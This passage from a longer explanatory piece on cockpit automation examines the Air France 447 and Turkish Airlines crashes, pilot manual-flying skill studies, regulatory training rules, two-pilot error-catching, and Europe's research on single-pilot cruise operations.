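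The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, then began to fall. By the time the captain returned, at about 02:11:42, it was passing 35,000 feet and descending at around 10,000 feet a minute, with its wings meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. The stall warning then stopped, during some of the worst of the stall, because its software rejected angle-of-attack data when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. This was meant to avoid false alarms, including on the ground. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the right action, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

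### Predicting speed from pitch and power

Pilots can estimate an aircraft's speed without a speed reading. In steady level flight the lift from the wings equals the aircraft's weight:

W = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C

Here W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, V the speed through it, S the wing area, and C the lift coefficient, which increases with the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) until the wing stalls. In level flight, the angle of the nose above the horizon, called pitch, shows the angle of attack. For a given weight, altitude and flap setting, a given pitch therefore corresponds to one speed. Engine power determines whether the aircraft can hold that speed. With too much power it accelerates or climbs, and with too little it slows or descends.

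If the speed reading is suspect, a crew can set a pitch and power known to produce a certain speed. If the reading returns, they can compare it with the speed that the current pitch and power should produce. The pitch and power readings come from gyroscopes and engine instruments, which ice in a pitot probe does not affect.

The equation also shows that the failed reading was implausible. If the A330 had slowed from 275 knots to 60 in level flight, its wings would have needed about 21 times the lift coefficient ((275 ÷ 60)² ≈ 21), which no airliner wing can produce. An aircraft still level at 2.5 degrees of pitch with cruise power had to be flying close to its earlier speed, so the safest response to the failure was to change very little.

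The precision of the check depends on the phase of flight. According to the BEA, one more degree of angle of attack corresponds to a loss of about 25 knots in cruise, against 5 knots during take-off or approach. The relation between pitch and speed is simplest in level flight, because in a climb part of the pitch angle comes from the upward path. But a pitch of 11 degrees, where 2.5 had been enough, was a warning that the aircraft was losing speed as it gained height.

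Airbus turned this into a procedure for unreliable airspeed. If the wrong readings endanger the flight, the crew first switch off the autopilot, flight directors and autothrust, then set pitch and power from memory. Above 10,000 feet, the settings were 5 degrees of pitch and climb power. Once the aircraft is stable, the crew look up more exact values in a table and work out which speed source is wrong.

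The same reasoning applied on the Turkish flight, where the airspeed indicator was working. An aircraft on the glide path with idle power, full flaps and a rising nose must be losing speed. Besides reading the airspeed indicator, the pilots could have recognised this by glancing at the throttles and the artificial horizon.

### Why the crew did not use the procedure

Neither co-pilot asked for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, even after the pilot monitoring had said that the speeds were gone. The BEA concludes that they did not connect the loss of speeds with the procedure. The warning system was little help because it listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot and autothrust and the change in the flight controls. They had to infer the common cause while flying by hand in turbulence at night.

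The pilots' training had given them little practice with unreliable airspeed. Each co-pilot's record lists one simulator exercise on it, in the 2008–2009 training season. The captain had done the same exercise, and another in 1997. In Airbus's training programme, the exercise began just after take-off, at 900 feet, when pilots need a steep climb and high power. This was poor preparation for cruising flight, where small changes in pitch have large effects.

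The flight directors may have made things worse. The procedure is to switch them off, but this crew left them on, and the command bars disappeared and returned several times. When visible again, the bars guided the pilot towards a target climb rate, at first 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400. A pilot who followed them would have kept the nose too high. If the pilot flying did this, he made a commission error, since the altitude and the stall warning contradicted the bars. Investigators could compare his inputs with the reconstructed bars, but could not establish whether he was looking at them.

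The BEA notes that training also presents flying too fast at altitude as a serious danger, although modern airliners are much less vulnerable to it than older ones. A crew without a reliable airspeed reading may therefore hesitate to lower the nose. Research on hearing under heavy workload suggests another possible reason the crew did not respond to the stall warning. People concentrating on displays can disregard an alarm that seems to contradict what they see.

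Investigators compared 17 events in similar conditions and found that those crews seldom used the "unreliable airspeed" procedure either. Some could not decide which of many warnings to deal with first. Others were sure the speeds were wrong and took the procedure's title to mean that it was for cases of doubt. Many considered the stall warning inconsistent with the situation. Boeing 747 pilots in a later simulator study also had trouble recognising failed instruments. However, the sustained nose-up inputs on Air France 447 were uncommon. In the 16 earlier incidents that Airbus analysed, the stall warning sounded briefly in six, and the highest angle of attack in those six was 4.5 degrees.

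### When automation stays on and when it withdraws

The Turkish Airlines autothrottle used only one of the aircraft's two altimeters. The Airbus flight computers compared three speed sources, rejected them when they disagreed and handed control to the pilots. Bainbridge wanted automation to fail conspicuously, and by that standard the Airbus performed better. But the crew could tell from its alarms only that automatic functions had been lost, not what had failed or what to do first. A crew can benefit from a conspicuous failure only if they recognise it and have practised the response.

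The A330's three pitot probes were of the same kind and flew through the same ice, so adding more would not have prevented the handover. Comparing three readings protects against one bad sensor. But if two fail in the same way, the middle value can also be wrong, and a computer that rejects the outlier may reject the only good reading. Pitch and power are a better cross-check in that case because they rely on different physical measurements.

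The two crews also faced different tasks. The Turkish crew needed to notice a slow change in an apparently normal approach, then take over from automation that was still running. An audible low-speed warning or a firm rule about breaking off the approach would help with that. The Air France crew knew at once that something had failed, but needed a practised response to stabilise the aircraft before they understood the cause. A crew could be good at one of these tasks and still fail at the other.

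### Known faults left to the pilots

Before both crashes, companies and regulators knew about the sensor problem but kept the equipment in service, partly because they expected pilots to cope.

Boeing's safety board had discussed two approaches in 2004 in which negative altimeter readings closed the throttles at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After simulator tests and a statistical analysis, it decided this was not a safety problem, since pilots had enough warnings to intervene. The Dutch Safety Board found two similar events on the same aircraft in the two days before the crash and learned of four later ones. All six crews landed safely after disconnecting some of the automation, which supports Boeing's view. But six safe landings are weak evidence of how a crew would cope with a late checklist, a trainee and a steep descent that hides the fault.

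The pilots' success also concealed how often the fault occurred. On the accident aircraft, investigators found 148 wrong altimeter readings in ten months, most of which no pilot had reported. Crews could not see some of the wrong readings. They did not write up others when the problem disappeared on the return flight or could not be reproduced on the ground. Boeing later estimated that 737s of this generation had produced 456 wrong readings without a failure warning in 2008, while it received 15 reports that year of altimeter faults affecting the automatic flight system. A manufacturer that judges a risk by the reports it receives will underestimate a fault that pilots routinely correct.

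Airbus reasoned similarly. It classified the loss of speed readings as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that crews were trained in the procedure. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 cruise incidents that suggested blocked probes, nine of them in 2008. Airbus had recommended a newer Thales probe in 2007, saying that it performed better in severe icing, but removed that claim from its recommendation in November 2008. In Thales tests in February 2009, the newer probe did perform better in the icing conditions tested, although no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft meets at high altitude.

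After two incidents, the airline Air Caraïbes replaced the older probes throughout its A330 fleet and asked the French authorities for their position. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the matter with Airbus and wrote on 30 March 2009 that the evidence did not justify making the change compulsory. Flight 447 crashed two months later. EASA had asked for yearly reports to see whether the incidents were increasing.

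The strongest defence of these decisions is that no aircraft can be free of faults, and a regulator has to rank them. Every crew in the earlier speed incidents had recovered, and changing a part can introduce new problems. But the ranking depended on how crews would respond, which nobody had measured in realistic conditions. When investigators looked at what crews had done, they found that few had used the procedure the classification relied on.

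### What changed afterwards

Boeing sent all 737 operators a notice about the Turkish accident within a week. The Dutch Safety Board asked for more reliable altimeters, an autothrottle that responded better to bad readings, an assessment of an audible low-speed warning, and regular practice in recovering from an approaching stall. European rules had required that practice only when a pilot qualified on a new aircraft type, so a captain could go many years without it. The FAA later ordered airlines to replace certain 737 autothrottle computers, because one undetected altimeter error could still trigger the landing mode early.

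After the Air France crash, EASA barred A330s and A340s from using the type of probe fitted to the aircraft. The BEA made 41 recommendations, on subjects including training, simulators, cockpit design and the captain's relief. It wanted pilots to practise flying by hand at high altitude and recovering from stalls, and asked regulators to consider displaying the angle of attack directly. In 2013 the FAA required US airlines to add simulator training in full stalls and in manual flight with unreliable airspeed. Standard stall recovery also changed. Pilots now lower the nose first, whereas many had learned to start by adding power.

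Better probes make handovers to the pilots less frequent, and training helps pilots respond when one happens. Pilots depend more on that training when handovers are rarer, as Bainbridge warned.

### The 2026 appeal ruling

In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the Flight 447 crash. It found that they had been negligent, but found no certain causal link between their negligence and the crash. In May 2026 the Paris appeal court overturned the acquittal and held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". It based its ruling on shortcomings in pilot training and the failure to act adequately on known pitot faults. Both companies denied responsibility, and the ruling is not final because of further appeals.

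The investigation supports much of that reasoning. The incidents had multiplied in 2008, a better probe existed, and the pilots had little preparation for losing their speed readings in cruise. The word "solely" is harder to reconcile with the BEA's account, which lists the crew's control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the causes. But the BEA was explaining an accident and expressly does not apportion blame in its reports. A court can accept that the pilots made errors and still hold the companies responsible for relying on them to respond correctly without preparing them.

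## Keeping manual skill: a Boeing 747 simulator study and the rules on manual flying

After the Air France crash, investigators and regulators wanted pilots to practise flying by hand. Manual flying takes two kinds of skill, which may fade at different rates. Hand skills are scanning the instruments and moving the controls. Thinking skills include keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering what comes next and recognising a faulty reading. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both in airline pilots for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* and found the hand skills mostly intact and the thinking skills in worse condition. If they are right, pilots who practise only the steering may be neglecting the thinking skills, which need practice more.

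### Hand-flying in the simulator

The 16 volunteers all flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines, and each took part in a session of about five hours built around a full simulator of that aircraft. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, 73 percent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. They also had an average of roughly 4,800 hours in aircraft without one, which gave them plenty of opportunity to learn the older methods.

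Each participant did all the flying. A working 747 pilot who was helping the researchers sat in the other seat. He carried out tasks on request but, unlike a real colleague, did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions. The results therefore show how often one pilot makes errors, but not how often a crew would fail to correct them.

To test hand skills, the researchers had pilots follow a programmed route in three ways: with the autopilot, by hand while following the flight director, and by hand from the basic instruments alone, which is called raw data flying. The route included an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. Pilots used the autopilot only on the arrival. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

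| Errors | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival, altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach, speed | not tested | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Missed approach, speed | not tested | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

Pilots seldom strayed off course, and the few who did so on the approach noticed quickly and broke it off. The only significant difference between the conditions was in speed during the missed approach, but the article is inconsistent about its direction. According to the text, errors were more likely with the flight director than on raw data, while the table shows the reverse. The odds ratio in the text, 9.0, matches the counts in the table: (12 ÷ 20) ÷ (2 ÷ 30) = 9. So the counts are right, and the only doubt is which condition had the 12 errors.

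It was probably raw data flying. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reprints the table with the columns in the same order. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director to stay in practice, but only two said so of raw data flying, which the article recommends doing more often. The sentence in the text seems to have swapped the two conditions.

On that reading, "mostly intact" is generous. Pilots flying on raw data missed more than a third of their assigned speeds in the busiest phase of the test. The other differences were not significant, but with 16 pilots the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Casner and colleagues describe the hand skills as somewhat rusty.

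### Navigating without the computer

The researchers then took away the flight management computer and had pilots navigate by ground radio beacons. A pilot using beacons has to follow the chart, know when the aircraft reaches each point and reset the equipment for the next leg. The computer does this once someone has entered the route, and a map display shows the aircraft's progress. All 16 pilots had learned to use beacons in training, but none still practised navigating by them alone.

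Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. Most of the trouble came later, when they had to check the chart and decide what to do next:

- Four pilots did not set the course for the final approach, and passed at least two nautical miles to the side of the point where they should have broken off the landing. Another three announced that point at least three miles too early or too late.
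- Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing.
- Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude that they had read from the chart and said aloud. They missed five altitude assignments between them, by 4,686 feet on average.

The last of these errors shows that pilots can call out an altitude and still not act on it. In a normal cockpit, though, the callout would have given the pilot monitoring a chance to notice the error.

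Only one of the 16 pilots finished without an error, although the overall error rate was about one in six (27 errors in 160 scored tasks). If every pilot had that chance of failing each of the ten tasks, only two or three would be expected to finish without an error. Some of the errors were still serious, because an aircraft below the minimum altitude may hit the ground.

Pilots call colleagues who depend on the programmed route "children of the magenta line" because many displays draw the route in magenta. Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines captain, popularised the phrase in a training lecture in the 1990s. These pilots had learned to navigate without the line and still had trouble when it was gone, although the phrase suggests people who never learned anything else.

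The study cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had given them the same test earlier in their careers. Beacon navigation is also harder than following a map, so pilots who used it every week might make some of the same mistakes. Testing a comparison group of such pilots would have helped to distinguish mistakes caused by lost skill from those caused by the difficulty of the task.

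### Three faults without a warning

For the last test, the researchers secretly switched off the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures. They then made the participant's altimeter lag, skewed the heading indicator, and finally blocked the air-pressure system so that every airspeed display was wrong. During the first two faults, other instruments in the cockpit still gave the correct reading. The table shows how the 16 pilots responded.

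| Fault | Said something was wrong | Visibly cross-checked | Found the cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their heading |
| All airspeed displays | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault. Casner told Inside Science (*How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance*, 2014) that the pilots were well aware of problems but had a weaker process for troubleshooting them, and that the industry was "not really teaching" how to plan an investigation.

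All five pilots who did not cross-check the altimeter left their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who cross-checked it. This is weak evidence that the check helped, because even if it made no difference, all five would be among the 12 who strayed about 18 percent of the time. Some of the 11 may have cross-checked only after drifting off, and the article does not give the order of events. The measure is also rough, since the researchers looked for a remark or a turn of the head, and at least two pilots found the cause without either.

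During the altimeter fault, the flight director still gave correct guidance. The 12 pilots who strayed disregarded it and followed their own altimeter. A habit of distrusting automation would not have helped them, because the automation was right. A third reading, such as the altimeter on the other side of the cockpit, would have shown which to believe.

With the airspeed fault, all the displays were wrong together, so the pilots needed the pitch-and-power method that the Air France 447 crew did not use. Fourteen of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Eight pilots got no more than two warnings before they sorted out the problem, and the other eight got between four and 13.

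Seven pilots said that their airlines' regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine on any of the faults. The researchers suggest that pilots are rehearsing a few familiar failures in airline training, which may not prepare them for others. But with so few pilots, the comparison could only have detected a large benefit.

### Wandering thoughts

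About every two minutes during normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They answered 1 for the task at hand, 2 for broader thoughts about the flight, such as planning ahead, and 3 for anything unrelated. Unrelated thoughts made up 20 percent of the answers with the autopilot on, 11.7 percent when pilots flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9 percent when they flew by hand on raw data. Taking away the flight management computer also reduced unrelated thoughts, from 20 percent to 5.

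Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that mind-wandering statistically accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in errors. Mind-wandering also correlated with the number of stall warnings in the airspeed test, at 0.76. The researchers suggest that some pilots had stopped following the flight while the computer navigated, and had lost their skills as a result.

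That is plausible, but the correlations also fit other explanations. A pilot who was tired or uninterested that day might both daydream and make mistakes without having lost any skill. Pilots who were always weaker navigators may also follow the computer less closely. The researchers measured attention and errors in the same session, so they could not tell whether years of inattention had come first.

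The small sample adds to the doubt. With 16 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.56 runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. One or two pilots with very high counts could account for much of the 0.76, since the stall warnings ranged up to 13. John Hansman of MIT, who was not one of the researchers, told Inside Science that 16 was a reasonable number for such expensive simulator work. Sixteen is reasonable for finding out what kinds of error pilots make, but too few to establish why they make them. A stronger test would assign pilots at random to follow the computer's work actively for some months, then compare their skills with those of other pilots.

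### How fast skills fade

Casner and colleagues took their distinction between hand and thinking skills from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer. That experiment trained pilots in instrument flying and retested them after four months without flying. Their well-learned hand skills had survived, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight had declined significantly. Working airline pilots, by contrast, fly all the time and could keep their thinking skills in use by checking the computer's work. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) compared airline pilots' handling with their recent flying and, by Casner's account, found some rustiness in hand skills too.

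Researchers in Delft tried to measure more exactly how manual control skills fade (Wijlens, Zaal and Pool, 2020, *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*). They trained 38 complete beginners, because working pilots could not stop flying for months. The beginners used a sidestick to keep a simulated airliner's pitch and roll close to a moving target. They did 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. One group came back after six months, another after three and six, and the last after two, four and six.

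Learning in such a task roughly follows the curve

y = a + (1 − F)ⁱ × (s − a)

Here y is the error on run i, s is the error at the start, a is the level at which improvement stops, and F is the share of the gap between y and a that a person closes with each run. In the group that had no practice for six months, F for pitch was 0.06 during training and 0.23 at the retest. Halving the gap takes about ten runs at the first rate and about three at the second. Relearning was therefore much faster than learning, although the gap was also smaller at the retest.

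The beginners had forgotten little by each group's first retest. Their average error had risen by 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 degrees in roll, so they had lost about a twentieth of their improvement from training in pitch and an eighth in roll. They had learned pitch control faster and so had more practice after mastering it, which may explain why they retained it better.

People retested after two months had lost about as much skill as people retested after six. Wijlens and colleagues think this suggests that skill falls quickly at first and then levels off, the opposite of what they had predicted. But with only 12 or 13 people in each group, finding no significant difference is weak evidence for that pattern. The researchers want at least twice as many people. Short refreshers seemed useful, as five runs, or seven and a half minutes, restored performance after two months but not fully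 after three.

This test measured only hand skill. The closest recent evidence on thinking skills is *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), an FAA-funded study of 24 Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 pilots. It compared pilots who were current with others who had been away for six to 12 months or for one to two years. In a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, knowledge of the flight computer and the autopilot's modes seemed to fade more than knowledge of basic flight controls. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates also suffered more than planning, prediction and communication. Pilots' rules of thumb, which a crew needs to check a calculated descent, also seemed to fade.

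Half of the pilots had trouble entering and checking a holding pattern, in which an aircraft circles while it waits. Current pilots were no better at it than the rest, so time away did not explain all of the difficulties. Some pilots also misremembered what they had just done, so asking pilots whether they feel proficient is an unreliable way to find out who needs practice. Each group had only eight people, so the results are suggestive at best.

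None of these studies gives a timetable for practice. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, tries to produce one with the formula R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt), where R is skill, t is time without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. He assumes that thinking skills fall by 30 percent in four months and sets the lowest acceptable level at 80 percent, so pilots would reach it after about two and a half months. But he attributes the 30 percent to Casner and colleagues, who tested their pilots only once and report no such figure. The formula also implies that skill keeps falling towards zero, while the Delft group's results suggest that manual skill levels off well above that.

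A document on an FAA website similarly misinterprets the 747 study, citing it as showing that cognitive skills "erode quickly if not practiced". The study tested the pilots only once, so it could reveal weak skills but could not show how quickly they had weakened.

### What regulators require and what they encourage

US law requires airline pilots to practise hand-flying in the simulator. Every 24 months, they must repeat the stall and unreliable-airspeed exercises that the FAA introduced in 2013, according to *Pilots*, the section of the federal regulations (eCFR) on "extended envelope training". They must also practise slow flight, an instrument departure and arrival, and recovery from an upset, which is an unintended extreme attitude or speed. The Flight Safety Foundation says airlines had until 2019 to comply, so the 747 pilots took their test before the airspeed exercise became compulsory.

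The FAA encourages manual practice on passenger flights but does not require it. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported a rise in handling errors and urged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when workload was low. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) went further, recommending that airlines "permit and encourage" hand-flying, at times for a whole departure or arrival and potentially for an entire flight. It says captains should decide case by case, weighing weather, terrain, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

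The FAA's 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management takes the same position. The FAA wants every pilot to be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand, but the circular is not legally binding. The FAA has also drafted a survey to ask 324 operators how they responded to the 2017 notice.

European airlines also have to train and test their pilots regularly. EASA added upset prevention and recovery to the standards for recurrent training, and Leonidov reports that this training has been mandatory since 2019. He also describes yearly proficiency checks, but found no US or European rule requiring regular hand-flying between them. The British version of the European rule, UK CAA's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, requires a check every 12 months on the normal operations described in the airline's manual. If the manual calls for using the autopilot almost all the time, this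 check may reveal little about how well pilots fly by hand.

In June 2025 EASA revised its advice on practising manual flying during passenger flights. According to EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA recommends manual practice "when feasible" and lets airlines set the conditions. The FAA's circular, as EASA describes it, suggests extensive manual flight in normal operations. EASA is more cautious and wants a careful assessment first. It also asks airlines to check their flight data for any rise in deviations. EASA made none of this mandatory and concluded that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive.

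### Is practice on passenger flights worth the risk?

Airlines that insist on automation have a reasonable case. An autopilot holds the flight path precisely and leaves both pilots free to watch for other problems, whereas hand-flying takes up much of one pilot's attention and gives the other more to monitor. In the 747 study, pilots made one altitude error in 48 assignments with the autopilot on and ten in 96 by hand. The errors averaged more than 700 feet, and controllers often keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically. The difference in error rates was not statistically significant, and a helpful second pilot would have caught some of the errors, but the result suggests the kind of risk that practice adds. Passengers bear that risk on every practice flight for a benefit that comes on the rare flight when the automation fails.

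The argument for practice is that simulator sessions are too infrequent to keep a skill fresh, so pilots may first discover in an emergency that they have lost it. Leonidov counts 73 events between 2010 and 2024 in which crews of passenger jets lost control in flight. In 41 of them, investigators cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. This shows that crews often mishandle such events, but not that more hand-flying would have prevented them, since late recognition is a failure of monitoring or understanding.

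Passenger flights are also poor places to practise for some emergencies. The FAA and EASA both discourage manual flying at the cruising levels where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. But 18 of Leonidov's 73 events happened in cruise or at high altitude, where an aircraft responds differently to the controls. Pilots have to practise for such events in a simulator.

The kind of practice also matters. Casner and colleagues conclude that following the flight director by hand is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, yet most of their pilots practiced that way. Raw data flying is better because the pilot has to interpret the instruments and manage the aircraft's speed and height. The FAA lists it among the combinations that airlines should allow. It also counts pitch and power, energy management and anticipation as manual flying skills. But a pilot who flies raw data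 along a programmed route with the map in view gets no practice in navigating without those aids.

Pilots can practise much of the thinking with the autopilot on. They can estimate the start of a descent before looking at the computer's figure, or work out the next heading from the chart. This adds little risk to a passenger flight. Casner and his co-authors suggest more active monitoring of this sort, along with practice on computer-based simulators, but they doubt whether people can keep up the monitoring with a system that seldom fails. Estimating at least gives the pilot something to do, but neither Casner's team nor the other researchers tested whether the habit preserves skill.

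The best-supported approach is therefore to combine raw data flying on quiet departures and arrivals, regular estimates while the autopilot is on, and simulator sessions with unfamiliar faults and high-altitude handling. No one yet knows how much of each a pilot needs, which supports the FAA's reluctance to set quotas.

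## Two pilots or one: a crew experiment and Europe's study of single-pilot cruise

In the 747 study, the other pilot deliberately let mistakes pass that it would have been his job to catch on an ordinary flight. How many mistakes a second person catches depends partly on how carefully each of the two looks and partly on whether they tend to miss the same things.

### When two people miss the same error

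Suppose two people check the same work, and each misses a share p of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a given error with probability p². But two pilots usually share displays, training and distractions, so their misses overlap. The correlation ρ measures this overlap. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two people always miss the same errors. The share of errors that gets past both is

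p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each person misses 10 percent of errors, the pair misses 1 percent when ρ is 0 and 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5. In the second case, if one person misses an error, the other has a 55 percent chance of missing it too. The second person still catches almost half of the errors the first one misses, but far fewer than multiplying the two rates would suggest. On the Turkish Airlines flight, all three pilots were busy during the last minute of the approach, so ρ was probably high.

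| Correlation between misses (ρ) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair's misses if each person misses 10% | 1% | 3.25% | 5.5% | 7.75% | 10% |
| Pair's misses if each person misses 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% |

The lower row matters because people may work less hard in company, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. If having a colleague raises each person's miss rate from 10 to 20 percent and ρ is 0.5, the pair misses 12 percent, more than the 10 percent one person would miss alone. Other research has found that people try harder when someone else is present, so Skitka could not predict from theory alone whether a second crew member would help.

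### Pairs and individuals with the same imperfect aid

Her experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same simulated flying task as in her comparison of people with and without a computer aid. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

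The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. Overall, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Skitka does not give separate averages for pairs and individuals, but judging by the spread of the scores, a gap of about 0.7 omission errors between them would have been statistically significant. If the two people in each pair had checked independently, the gap would have been about 1.5, which the experiment would very probably have detected. But it could easily have missed the effect of a second person who prevented a quarter of the omissions.

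The aid itself probably causes the overlap. If both students wait for its announcements before looking, neither looks when it is silent. Of the other remedies Skitka tried, only teaching students about the two types of error helped, and that reduced only commission errors.

These pairs were students with a few minutes of practice and no training in working as a crew. NASA ran a parallel simulator study with trained crews of professional pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem there too. That study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it doesn't show how many more of these errors a single pilot would have made.

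### Training crews to challenge each other

Airlines teach crew resource management rather than assume that two people will automatically check each other. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes it as applying knowledge of human behaviour so that teams use all their resources well. The training grew out of accidents in the 1970s. As aircraft became more reliable, a larger share of crashes involved crew error, among them the Eastern Airlines crash near Miami and that of a United Airlines flight that ran out of fuel. A simulator study by Ruffell Smith then suggested that a crew's performance was related to how the captain led and communicated.

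The first courses borrowed from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles. Many pilots disliked the courses, and it was hard to tell whether pilots applied the lessons in the cockpit. Over two decades, airlines shifted the focus to behaviour that an instructor can observe, which they now train and assess alongside technical skills during full simulated flights.

In the "verbalize, verify, monitor" technique, one pilot says what he is about to do, the other checks it against the plan, and both watch the result. Crews also learn to expect errors from everyone, including the captain, which makes it less awkward to point one out. A junior pilot with important information is supposed to keep trying, rephrasing it if necessary, until the captain has clearly received it. If the captain doesn't respond, the junior pilot can move to the next step in the FAA's sequence,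 which is to state the deviation, suggest a correction and then take the controls.

In terms of the formula, saying an intention aloud can reduce p, because a colleague can hear the mistake. But it can raise ρ if the colleague simply agrees. Shively and colleagues give "Is the next turn to the right?" as an example of a useful question. Asking which way the next turn goes might be safer, since the other pilot would have to look at the chart before answering.

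Accident records can't show how well all this works. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 major airline accidents involving crew error and found that pilots had failed to monitor or challenge each other in 31 of them. The review can't show how often monitoring and challenging succeed, because a flight on which the first officer catches the captain's mistake never enters an accident database. Freeze (2022), in *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article for the US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), concedes that nobody keeps statistics on accidents that pilots avert.

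### When a pilot cannot fly

The evidence for a second pilot is clearer when the first becomes incapacitated. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a study of flights with only one pilot, cites US figures for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all of them in single-pilot operations. Charter flying differs from airline flying in other ways, and the figures come from accident data, which may leave out single pilots who recovered in time. Still, the airline figures are strong evidence that one pilot can deal with the other's incapacitation.

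Complete medical incapacitation occurs less than once per million flight hours, but partial impairment seems to be far more common. In a survey for the same European project, pilots reported noticing "subtle incapacitation" in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a two-and-a-half-hour cruise period would include an episode about once in 200 flights. The estimate is rough, because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include pilots who were just very tired. It also leaves out episodes that no colleague noticed.

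Pilots do not always notice immediately when a colleague is incapacitated either. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took a minute and a half on average to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes.

### The proposal to let one pilot sleep

European rules require two pilots on airliners. On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns resting while two remain at the controls. This is why Air France 447 had two co-pilots in the seats while its captain slept. Two-pilot crews may use "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to recover before taking control.

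Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly the cruise alone for two to two and a half hours while the other slept, and both would be on duty for take-off and landing. Manufacturers approached EASA about eMCO and about a later step, flying the whole route with one pilot. EASA commissioned Dutch and German research centres to find out whether eMCO could be as safe as today's flights. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), published in June 2025, presents the findings from a literature review, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments.

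### A wrong diversion, and who corrected it

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In each of two scenarios, one pilot, usually a first officer, stayed at the controls while the captain left. For 15 minutes after being called back, the captain was not allowed to act or take part in decisions. This delay simulated sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking that impairs thinking.

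In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill near Portugal, seemed to recover and then became critical. Meanwhile the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed. Four of the nine lone pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Some pilots said afterwards that they had not called at once mainly because of operational pressure, and the more experienced ones often said that their priority was to reach the destination. A lone pilot therefore has to judge, without a colleague's advice, when to call for help. Those who called early tended to have less work to do alone.

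One first officer turned towards Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He discovered the mistake only after the captain returned and they reviewed the decision from the beginning, going through the facts, options and risks together. The crew then diverted to Faro. The error would have delayed them by only a few minutes, but it could have been more serious if they had found it during the approach. In another crew, the returning captain first picked Lisbon because he had overlooked the notice about the airport, so having two pilots in the cockpit did not prevent that mistake.

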